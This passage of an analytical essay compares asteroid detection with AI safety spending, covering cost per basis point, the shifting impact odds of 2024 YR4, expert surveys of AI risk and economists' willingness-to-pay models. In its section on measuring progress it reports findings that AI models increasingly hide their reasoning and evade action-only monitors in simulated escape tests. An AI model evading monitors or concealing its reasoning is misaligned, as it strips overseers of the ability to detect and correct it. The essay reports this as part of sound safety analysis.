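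The basis-point scale also omits most of the asteroid search's benefit, which was saving people from impacts that humanity would survive. The search cost about $3,700 per life saved in this way, counting only people alive today. The AI example costs $2,500 per life if the catastrophe would kill everyone, since reducing the risk by one basis point would save an expected 800,000 present lives. The AI example is therefore only about 1.5 times as cost-effective as the past search. It is still far more cost-effective than finding the remaining asteroids of 1 to 10 km, which costs about $1.5 million per life.

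### How wrong the inputs would have to be

The main objection to treating this ranking as a finding is that the assumed effect of AI safety spending is a guess. Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." Hazem says much the same of the 5% per doubling estimate, which came from a forum comment. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists.

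Gan's model also depends on a guess about how productive safety research is. At the productivity that fits the AI Futures Project's judgements, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the monthly danger every 2.9 months. If the true productivity is less than 57% of that, no policy can keep the danger under the proposed monthly limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

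Defenders of the ranking can reply that a gap of thousands or millions leaves room for very large errors. The table below shows how far one AI input would have to fall, with the others unchanged, before the asteroid programme became the cheaper one:

| Asteroid programme | AI risk would have to be below | Or $1 billion would have to remove less than |
|---|---|---|
| Past search, Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 210,000 | 1 part in 11 million of the risk |
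| Past search, Matheny's assumptions | 0.47% | 1 part in 11,000 |
| Remaining 10 km asteroids, Newberry | 1 in 360 million | 1 part in 18 billion |
| Remaining 10 km asteroids, Matheny's assumptions | 1 in 360,000 | 1 part in 18 million |

The reply fails for the past asteroid search if Matheny was right about extinction and deflection. In a 2022 tournament that Hazem cites, forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. At that risk, the AI example costs $26 billion per basis point, compared with $21 billion for the asteroid search. Someone who trusts those forecasters and thinks a 10 km impact would kill everyone can reasonably believe the asteroid search was better value.

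But that search has already been done, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for anyone choosing today, and the reply is much stronger there. Even on the assumptions most favorable to asteroid detection, the AI example would have to be wrong by a factor of 18,000 for finding the remaining asteroids to be as cost-effective. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from each impact by a 1 to 10 km asteroid lowers the cost of finding the remaining asteroids from $36 trillion to about $16 trillion, which reduces the factor to 8,000.

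Several smaller errors could multiply to a factor of 18,000. The ranking would reverse if the risk, the share removed and the cost were each 26 times less favourable than in the example. The risk would then be 0.19%, and removing one part in 26,000 of it would cost $26 billion. These assumptions are more pessimistic than any of the published estimates, including the low case of 10,000 researchers working for 20 years. If that case means a 1% chance of removing a hundredth of a 5% risk, it costs up to $600 billion per basis point, one-sixtieth of the $36 trillion at which the ranking would reverse.

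So the ranking holds up well against errors of size, provided that safety work reduces the risk at all.

### If safety work raises the risk

*When is AI safety research harmful* describes one way that some safety work could make a catastrophe more likely. Research that gets AI systems to do what people want also makes them more useful, so companies deploy them more widely. If safety is very hard to achieve, companies will wrongly believe that some of these systems are safe.

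Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's estimate, believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also commenting on it, argues that even worthless work does harm by distracting people, and that the hard part is having a positive effect at all. The SoGive review raises the possibility that warnings about powerful AI attracted people who wanted to build it, and notes that members of the community worried about AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

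The break-even table can't deal with this objection, because making a positive number smaller never turns it negative. A simple extension of the example can. Suppose the $1 billion either removes one thousandth of the risk or adds the same amount:

| Chance that the work does harm | Expected effect, compared with no chance of harm | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $2 billion |
| 10% | 80% | $2.5 billion |
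| 30% | 40% | $5 billion |
| 45% | 10% | $20 billion |
| 50% | None | Infinite |
| 55% | Raises the risk | No price |

Another comment on Hazem's post reports that Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small AI safety project give a 30% chance that any effect it has is harmful. If good and bad effects are equally large, that multiplies the price by only 2.5. The project still ranks above detecting the remaining asteroids until the chance of harm is within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%. A small change in a funder's estimate, from 45% to 55%, therefore takes the spending from thousands of times better than asteroid detection to worse than doing nothing.

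The answer probably differs from project to project, so an average for the whole field is of limited use to a funder. The SoGive review suggests favouring work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Dickens would prefer theoretical work that doesn't directly help companies sell AI, and advises people not to enter the field until they can explain how past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. Asteroid surveys have much less of this problem because a catalogue of orbits doesn't make an impact more likely, although Newberry warns that deflection technology could be misused.

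## Why asteroid risk is better quantified than AI risk

Astronomers use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit Earth, and later observations soon show whether it will. No similar calculation exists for an AI catastrophe, which depends on future systems and on what companies and governments do with them. The published figures for AI are opinions, and well-informed people's estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. The asteroid figures are better only for the chance of an impact, since whether humanity would survive one is also a matter of opinion.

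### The two risks, input by input

| Input | Asteroids | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Craters on Earth and the Moon, and one mass extinction | None |
| Source of the danger | Objects that astronomers can count | Systems that developers keep replacing |
| What determines the outcome | Gravity and some small, known forces | Choices by developers, users and states, and how future systems behave |
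| Reaction to countermeasures | None | Developers, rival states and the systems themselves may react |
| Chance of extinction if it happens | Assumed | Assumed |
| Share averted | Assumed, with one deflection test on a small asteroid | Assumed |

Humanity's long survival puts an upper bound on estimates of asteroid risk, but the history of AI is too short to provide a useful bound. Five years without an AI catastrophe would be more likely than not even if the chance of one were 12% a year, and those years would be weak evidence about the risk from the stronger systems that came next.

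Asteroids are also easier to forecast because they do not react to being watched. A commenter in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), an online discussion, remarks that nobody has to worry about asteroids becoming sneaky in response. People do react to forecasts about AI. If a warning leads governments to act and no catastrophe follows, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or the action worked.

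### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. The asteroid is about 60 m across, big enough to devastate a city but too small to threaten humanity.

Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy, calculate impact probabilities independently from the same public observations. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, reports that all three soon found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate then rose for more than seven weeks:

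| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| About 21 January 2025 | 0.5% to 0.99%, depending on the centre |
| 27 January | Just over 1% at all three centres |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA), 2.3% (Italian group) |
| 19 February | 1.5% (NASA) |
| 20 February | 0.28% (NASA) |
| Late February | 0.004% (NASA), 0.001% (ESA) |

The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of its size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, NASA, 2025). The peak came just after a full moon had made the sky too bright for observations for about a week. By then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could follow it. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues credit the sudden fall in the estimate to observations from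 some of the largest ground-based telescopes (*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026).

In January the centres' estimates of the impact probability differed by a factor of two. Analysts met to compare how much weight the centres gave to each observation, which observations they had rejected and how they handled timing errors. By 27 January all three estimates had passed 1%. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a NASA presentation from the following week, describes the centres' agreement since then as excellent. The analysts could resolve the difference because they were working from the same data and the same laws of motion.

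Astronomers also knew what evidence would show whether the asteroid would hit. The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that the Arecibo radio telescope, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact early on. Arecibo had cost about $10 million a year to maintain, which gives a rough price for getting the answer sooner.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

Observations can only narrow an asteroid's path to a range of possible paths, which put the asteroid somewhere along a strip of space on the date of a possible impact. The chance of impact is roughly the fraction of that strip that Earth covers, with more weight on the more likely positions.

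New observations shorten the strip. ESA (2025) explains that while Earth is still inside the strip, the planet fills a larger fraction of it, so the probability of impact rises. When the strip no longer reaches Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing. The drop is usually quick, which is why the chance of impact halved in one day after rising for weeks.

The same thing happened with the Moon, and the published figures are detailed enough to check. After astronomers ruled out a 2032 impact on Earth, the asteroid could still have hit the Moon that day. NASA put the chance at 1.7% in late February 2025 and later at 3.8%. In June, after an observation by the James Webb Space Telescope, NASA (2025) raised it to 4.3%.

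By then the asteroid was too faint for any ground-based telescope to see until 2028. The Webb telescope found it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was the faintest near-Earth object anyone had detected. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it will miss the centre of the Moon by 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. NASA (2026) has also ruled out a lunar impact. The new orbit rules out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

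Before these observations, the best estimate put the asteroid about 9,800 km from the middle of the zone in which it would hit the Moon. That zone was 2,630 km wide, and the typical error in the estimate was 23,000 km. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a hit comes to 4.2%, close to the published 4.3%. The next table keeps the best estimate where it was and changes only the error:

| Typical error | Chance of hitting the Moon |
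|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 23,000 km (the actual figure) | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

Reducing the error without moving the best estimate would therefore have raised the probability of impact before lowering it. The Webb observations cut the error to 720 km, but they also moved the best estimate about 11,600 km further from the Moon. This put the impact zone 28 typical errors away from the best estimate.

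A rise like this doesn't mean that the earlier figures were too low. If astronomers expected a probability to go up on average, they should already have raised it. An asteroid with a correctly calculated 0.05% chance of impact has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 1%. If more than 1 in 20 such asteroids reached 1%, and 1% of those hit, the original chance of impact would have been higher than 0.05%.

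Astronomers rate impact threats from 0 to 10 on the Torino scale, which combines the probability of an impact with its destructive power. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, usually briefly. Only 2024 YR4 and the much larger Apophis have reached level 3 in the past 25 years.

Farnocchia compared the alert with the long-run impact rate. An asteroid of this size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years, so an asteroid with a 1% chance of impact should turn up about once in 50 years. Farnocchia also simulated how further observations might change the impact probability, which would most likely fall below 0.1% but would pass 20% in the worst case. Nobody could run such a simulation for AI risk, because we don't know which future observations should change the estimate, or by how much.

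### What researchers and forecasters say about AI

Estimates of AI extinction risk come from asking people. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when researchers were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI.

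The second answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the narrower wording doubled the estimate. A third version limited the question to the next 100 years, and the median was still 5%. These researchers know a great deal about AI, but the survey can't measure the risk to within a factor of two.

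The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 focused more on how people reached their answers. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and 80 experts on particular risks. They forecast alone, then argued in teams for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports their final estimates and defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

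| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, median | Experts on that risk, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Natural causes other than disease | About 0.004% | About 0.004% |

The groups agreed about the risk from natural causes, which include asteroids and volcanoes, but differed eightfold about AI. Their figure for natural causes isn't necessarily accurate, though. It is 40 times Matheny's estimate of the extinction risk from 10 km asteroids before any search for them. Volcanoes may explain some of the difference, but people also find it hard to judge probabilities as small as one in a million.

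Months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement over AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller experiment the organisers ran next, in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which still left the worried group's median 167 times higher.

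As far as the organisers could tell, the two sides understood each other. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous and how strong the evidence for an unusual claim should be before anyone accepts it. The three asteroid centres didn't have this problem because they already agreed on how to turn observations into a probability.

*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may fail to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, although the participants in the eight-week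 debate knew them well and still disagreed.

The two groups' forecasting records so far are only weak evidence of whose estimate of extinction risk is better. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so, which is a reason to give their 0.38% less weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found no clear link between people's accuracy on such short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

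### Measuring progress

Completeness shows how much of the impact risk a search has dealt with. The measure stays useful because the population of large asteroids hardly changes, so last year's catalogue is still almost as complete this year.

AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. The best public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, so a safety test from last year tested much weaker systems.

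METR's figures measure capability, not danger. A model that can work for 27 hours could do more harm than one that can work for an hour, but it could also do more safety research. The figures don't show whether the chance of a catastrophe has gone up or down, or what safety work has contributed.

People's ability to oversee AI systems would be a more useful measure, and it is declining. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other software can check it for signs of trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their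 actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace checking visible reasoning.

Even a good score on such tests would not be equivalent to completeness. Astronomers can estimate from repeat detections how many asteroids they have missed. Researchers could try something similar with AI by running two monitors and checking how much of the bad behaviour found by one the other also found. But a model that hides its behaviour from one monitor may well hide it from both. The overlap would then be high even though both monitors were missing the most dangerous behaviour.

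AI safety work also has no agreed total to measure progress against. A survey that has found 790 of an estimated 830 asteroids has about 40 left to find, so its funders can see that the work is nearly finished. A laboratory that fixes faults in a model can't tell how many remain, or whether the next model will have the same ones. Funders of AI safety could therefore easily stop too early or keep paying for work that no longer helps.

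### Where the asteroid figures are no better

Extinction risk depends on both the probability of impact and the chance that an impact causes extinction. For asteroids over 10 km, combining published impact rates with assumed chances of extinction gives an extinction risk, before any search, of between 1 in 500 million and 1 in 1 million per century. This 500-fold range is wider than the 167-fold gap between the worried and sceptical groups' estimates of AI risk.

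The comparison slightly overstates how uncertain asteroid risk is relative to AI risk, because it uses extreme assumptions for asteroids but group medians for AI, and individual opinions about AI vary more than the medians do. Still, it shows that good orbital data doesn't produce a precise estimate of extinction risk. Uncertainty about the share of that risk averted adds another factor of ten.

AI is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can experiment on existing models, whereas nobody can test how civilisation would cope with a 10 km impact. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether their methods detect it. The results may not carry over to much stronger systems, but they can show that a particular safety method fails.

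All the estimates of asteroid extinction risk are also tiny. The highest, 1 in 1 million per century, is 1,200 times smaller than the AI sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, although the sceptics' figure also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. Uncertainty about asteroid risk therefore has much less effect on a comparison of the two risks, but it matters a great deal when working out how cost-effective a survey was.

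### Whether asteroid detection is an unusual case

Longtermists often use asteroid surveys to show that spending money to improve the far future can be worthwhile. Thorstad argues that the surveys are a special case and lend little support to work on other risks. Most attempts to influence the far future face three problems: their effects fade, good and bad effects are so hard to predict that they largely cancel out, and decision-makers don't know about the best options.

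Thorstad thinks the Spaceguard Survey largely avoided all three. Survival can last a very long time, astronomy has a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress already knew of an affordable way to search. AI safety does worse on each point. The industry is so large and well funded that even rich donors struggle to influence it. Thorstad gives the example of effective altruist donors who put $30 million or more into OpenAI, hoping to make it more careful about safety. Many later felt it had not been, and the money may have helped build dangerous systems. People also disagree about whether any known safety project works.

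The argument about harmful side effects distinguishes asteroids from AI, but Thorstad's objection about the risks in later centuries applies to both.

To show how much a poor forecast should count, Thorstad borrows a rule from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. It starts from the assumption that a project is as likely to do harm as good, and adjusts a forecast of its effect like this:

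Adjusted effect = forecast effect ÷ (1 + (typical error in the forecast ÷ typical size of real effects)²)

A forecast should be halved if its typical error is as large as the typical effect, and divided by 101 if the error is ten times as large. An asteroid forecast with a small error would hardly change, so the rule can reverse its ranking against a forecast with a large error.

In the example used earlier, AI safety work was 18,000 times cheaper per unit of risk removed than finding the remaining large asteroids, even on the assumptions most favourable to asteroids. Cancelling that advantage would take an error about 134 times the typical effect, which is possible in a field with no measurements. But the rule for reducing uncertain forecasts also assumes that real effects follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones almost impossible. Someone who thinks a few projects matter enormously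 should therefore reduce the forecasts by less.

In the discussion that Mathers started, a commenter, Trammell, replies that Thorstad's argument had been refuted before it was written. Any donor can give to a group that supports asteroid monitoring, such as the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that such a gift does more good in the long run than the best global health charity does in the short run. If so, the best use of a donation always does most of its good in the far future, even if asteroids are a special case.

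Others in the discussion object that this defends longtermism with a cause that few longtermists put first. Most longtermists favour work on AI, where the evidence is much weaker. Trammell answers that the reply was meant only to show that Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow, not to defend AI safety. Another commenter doubts that asteroid monitoring still needs the money.

Trammell's logic is right, but the claim about asteroid monitoring is less secure than it looks. On the smallest of the paper's three estimates of the future population, bed nets save lives far more cheaply than finding the remaining large asteroids would. So even the best-measured example in this debate depends on a guess about how many people will live in the future. The paper's figures also cover a whole search, so they are little help in estimating what a small donation to a charity would add.

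### Favouring risks because they are measurable

Good measurements make an estimate of a risk more trustworthy, but they don't make the risk large. A funder who supports only programmes with measured effects in practice treats all others as worthless, even though their effects are unknown.

Suppose an asteroid search is certain to reduce extinction risk by 1 in 3 billion, while a second project has a 1% chance of reducing it by a basis point and a 99% chance of doing nothing. The second project reduces the risk by 1 in 1 million on average, about 3,000 times as much. A funder who insisted on a measured result would choose the search, and would be wrong if those probabilities were right. But if the second project also had a 1% chance of *raising* the risk by a basis point, its average effect would be zero. Research into whether a project could do harm may therefore be more useful to a funder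 than a more precise estimate of its benefits.

The preference for measurable or frequent risks can also distort decisions about which asteroids to prioritise. Marks (2022) argues that planetary defence relies too much on the probability of impact and so concentrates on asteroids that could destroy a city, because they are the most likely to hit. A full assessment would also include the size of the disaster, since an object like the one that made the Chicxulub crater could cause human extinction.

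The criticism is weaker for large asteroids than for large comets. Nearly all large asteroids are already in the catalogue, but no survey can measure what fraction of large comets has been found. Astronomers add thousands of small asteroids to the catalogue every year, which is visible progress towards the 140 m goal but leaves the risk from large comets about the same.

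## What asteroid budgets show about willingness to pay

Governments value a life at millions of dollars when they regulate cars or chemicals. It is less clear that they would pay as much per life to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, and asteroid budgets are the nearest thing to a test. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) calculates that US asteroid spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the usual figure. Reasonable corrections give values from $50,000 to $25 million, so the budgets are only weak evidence that people care little about extinction.

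### Jones's case for spending on AI risk

Chevalier was replying to a fellow economist, Jones (2025), whose *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* calculates how much the United States should spend to make AI less likely to kill everyone, counting only people alive today. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to fight a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

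How much to spend also depends on how far the money reduces the risk. At the best level of spending, one more dollar does as much good spent on safety as on anything else, which gives:

Safety spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a 1% risk, both meant as cautious values, Jones gets:

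0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP

In Jones's fuller model, the risk of extinction ten years from now is 1%. Half of that risk remains however much is spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. A life is worth $7.5 million instead of $10 million, because people will have fewer years left by then. The best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

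The answer is zero when even the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of it. Jones's approximate test for this is:

Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years of spending × value of removing all of it < 1

In the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The left side would fall below 1 if the initial risk were 0.1% or if spending were five times less effective. The AI sceptics in the eight-week debate described earlier put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, so with their estimate the model gives zero spending.

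### Why 15.8% looks too high

That test should not include the number of years. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, and that half is worth 30% of a year's GDP. The average return is therefore 30 cents per dollar, whether the country spends that much for one year or ten. The first dollars return slightly more, but still only about 42 cents each, so on Jones's baseline inputs the best amount to spend is nothing.

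The 15.8% seems to come from the same mistake. The March 2025 version of the model compares ten years of risk reduction with only one year's cost. Over ten years, 15.8% adds up to 1.58 years' GDP, but removing *all* of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years' GDP.

After this correction, the right answer is 15.8% for a risk of 10% and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. Those two risks were the median answers in the AI Impacts survey of researchers, although the survey didn't ask specifically about the next ten years. Someone who expects that much risk within a decade can keep Jones's conclusion. Most simulations in the main set would give zero, since none has a risk above 2%.

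The short formula is more defensible. It gives 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per American over the whole period. Spread over ten years, that is $34 billion a year nationally, about 150 times what the AI safety field received in 2025. The results differ because the short formula's constant elasticity makes the first dollars extremely productive, while the fuller model gives them a low, fixed return.

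The fuller model assumes a far lower return on AI safety spending than anyone else does. In it, spending a year's GDP of $31 trillion lowers the risk by 25 basis points, or $1.2 trillion per basis point. A basis point is worth only $340 billion to Americans at $10 million per life. The published estimates of what AI safety work costs are all $40 billion per basis point or less, and at those prices the first dollars are easily worth spending. The case for a large AI safety budget therefore depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

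A programme costing 8% of GDP would also leave noticeably less money for everything else, including other precautions, whereas asteroid surveys cost too little for this to matter. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society shouldn't always avert every catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test.

### How Chevalier gets $0.75 million

Chevalier accepts that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but doubts that the usual value placed on a life predicts what governments will pay. That value is estimated from what people pay to reduce dangers such as car crashes, which don't threaten everyone at once, and the people who pay for car safety get most of the benefit. Asteroid defence resembles AI safety in both respects. An impact could kill everyone, and a country that prevents one protects the whole world.

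The calculation starts with a 1 in 700,000 yearly chance of an impact that might end civilisation. To this Chevalier adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of an impact that could destroy a city, multiplied by the 2% of the Earth's surface that the United States covers:

1/700,000 + (2% × 1/20,000) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year

Chevalier guesses that NASA's work since 2015, including DART, has halved this risk. Over Jones's ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With a "generously estimated" cost of $3 billion and 340 million Americans:

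$3 billion ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 340 million) = about $0.75 million per life

### What corrections do to the figure

The calculation counts the loss of one American city as the death of all 340 million Americans. If such a strike killed a million people, preventing half of these strikes would save about 5 expected lives in ten years, out of the roughly 4,000 that Chevalier counts. Excluding city strikes raises the implied value of a life to $1.2 million.

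The other corrections are larger. Each row below makes one change to the $1.2 million version:

| Correction | Direction | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
| The impact kills a quarter of people, not everyone | Up | $4.9 million |
| Earlier surveys had already removed 95% of the risk by 2015 | Up | $25 million |
| Spending was $2 billion | Down | $820,000 |
| The benefit lasts a century instead of ten years | Down | $120,000 |
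| Lives in every country count | Down | $52,000 |
| All of these | Down | $280,000 |

Of the rows that raise the figure, the second matters most. One impact in 700,000 years is the long-run rate for asteroids about 1 km across. NASA had found nearly all of these by 2015, so its later work could halve only the remaining risk.

The $2 billion is Chevalier's upper limit for spending from 2015 to 2024, and it includes money for NEO Surveyor, which hasn't reduced any risk yet. Using a century is reasonable because Chevalier describes the halving as permanent, apart from some upkeep.

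After all corrections, the implied value per life is about a tenth of the income-scaled world average of $3 million. This figure still depends on a guess that the work halved the risk. If the work removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk, the implied value would be $2.8 million per life, which is close to the average and would no longer suggest underspending.

The inference is also limited because the amount a buyer paid is only the minimum they were willing to pay. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming constant returns, which means a government could have kept buying safety at the same price but chose to stop. Chevalier acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value, and returns on asteroid detection diminish steeply.

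A better test is whether a government still spends when saving one more life is expensive. The NEO Surveyor telescope costs $1.6 billion and would save roughly 1,100 lives worldwide if every warning worked. If the deaths would have been spread evenly across the world's population, about 47 of those lives are American, so the telescope costs $34 million per American life saved. The United States is buying it anyway, so it either gives foreign lives some weight or wants the telescope partly for other reasons, such as science and jobs.

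Chevalier finds a similar pattern in Europe. The Hera mission cost about $398 million over several years. On a generous estimate, Europe now spends about half as much per person as the United States, and studies also put the value of a European life at about half that of an American life. Other countries spend very little.

### Earlier arguments that the budget is too small

Posner's rule that prevention spending should equal the expected loss can also be used to find the probability of disaster at which a given budget would be right. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, that Posner does this by dividing yearly spending by the loss a disaster would cause. In 2004 the world spent about $4 million on asteroids. Dividing that by the $3 quadrillion loss in Posner's example gives a yearly probability of 1 in 750 million. Posner estimated a probability 3,000 times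 higher and therefore concluded that spending should rise.

By the same method, spending on the risk of a 10 km asteroid seemed about right, but only because Posner valued each life at $50,000. He proposed cutting the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below 1 in a million, partly because he thought people ignore such risks. Parson rejects this because people overestimate tiny risks that they dread or can't control. At the normal value of a life, spending on the 10 km risk was also too low.

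Parson's more basic objection is that the rule compares totals when it should compare the next dollar with what it buys. Spending should equal the expected loss only if 1% more spending always cuts the risk by 1%. If it cuts the risk by less, the right amount is:

Spending = elasticity × probability × loss

This is Jones's short formula in different terms. In Posner's example, an elasticity of 1 justifies spending the whole expected loss of $12 billion a year. An elasticity of 0.01, which Jones uses for AI, justifies $120 million, slightly less than NASA's planetary defence budget in 2023. A small budget can also mean that the job was cheap. NASA found most of the large asteroids for about $50 million. Parson nevertheless agreed with Posner that governments in 2004 should have been doing more.

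Before the Spaceguard Survey began, the lawyers Gerrard and Barber (1997) made a similar argument in *Asteroids and Comets*, which Matheny cites. They started from an estimate that four impacts in every million years each kill a billion people. That averages 4,000 deaths a year, about as many as drown in the United States. Valuing each life at $4–8 million, they estimated that detection would warrant spending $16–32 billion a year, over a thousand times what astronomers were asking for.

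This estimate also treats the whole expected loss as the right budget, and it values every life in the world at American rates. It is out of date because surveys have since lowered the expected deaths to about 180 a year. With that figure, the same method gives $0.7–1.4 billion, two to five times the roughly $300 million that Chevalier reports for 2025.

A much lower estimate is based on what Americans would pay to protect themselves. According to a review in Reason magazine, Posner assumed that the average American would pay $70 a year to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Scaled down to the risk from asteroids, that is $3.50 per person a year, or about $1 billion for the whole country.

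Posner treats the small budget as a mistake, while the economist William Nordhaus treats it as evidence of what people want. Another economist, Martin Weitzman, had argued that the possibility of total ruin could outweigh any ordinary cost. According to Bailey's *How Much Should We Pay to Avoid the Tiny Risk of Total Destruction?*, Nordhaus replied that by this reasoning the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid impact. People don't pay such sums, but a budget alone can't show whether voters considered the risk and decided against paying or never thought about it.

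### Which explanations carry over to AI

Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths it involves. If so, they would also pay less to prevent extinction by AI. But Jones counts only what people would pay for their own survival, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay less for that just because everyone else would die too. Chevalier also cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of Americans gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. But respondents didn't have to pay for what they favoured, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would pay.

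People may also misjudge small probabilities. Gerrard and Barber cite flood insurance studies in which people's willingness to pay depended heavily on whether they knew of others who had suffered a similar disaster. Nobody is confirmed to have died in an asteroid impact. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by the law professor Jonathan Wiener, gives this lack of vivid examples as one reason societies neglect rare catastrophes, and numbness to very large death tolls as another.

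This explanation only partly applies to AI. Many estimates of AI risk are 1% or more, so people don't have to grasp the difference between one in a million and one in a billion. But there is also no past AI catastrophe to learn from, and Chevalier asks how voters could judge whether their government is spending enough when the probability is subjective.

The third explanation is that countries leave the cost to others. A country of 10 million people receives about one eight-hundredth of the lives that an asteroid survey saves, so it has little reason to pay. Yet Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) describes asteroid defence as a "best-shot" good, which one country can provide for everyone. By contrast, one country's cuts to greenhouse gases achieve little if the rest keep polluting. In experiments by the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison, free-riding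 could be worse with best-shot goods than with other public goods, although people contributed more to every kind of good than simple theory predicts.

Free-riding affected who paid for the large-asteroid search, but the search still went ahead. On Newberry's figures, its benefits to Americans alone were worth over a hundred times its cost. Some AI safety research is similar, because one laboratory can pay for a method that all the others copy. At $2 billion per basis point of existential risk reduced, the United States would gain from funding such research even if no other country contributed.

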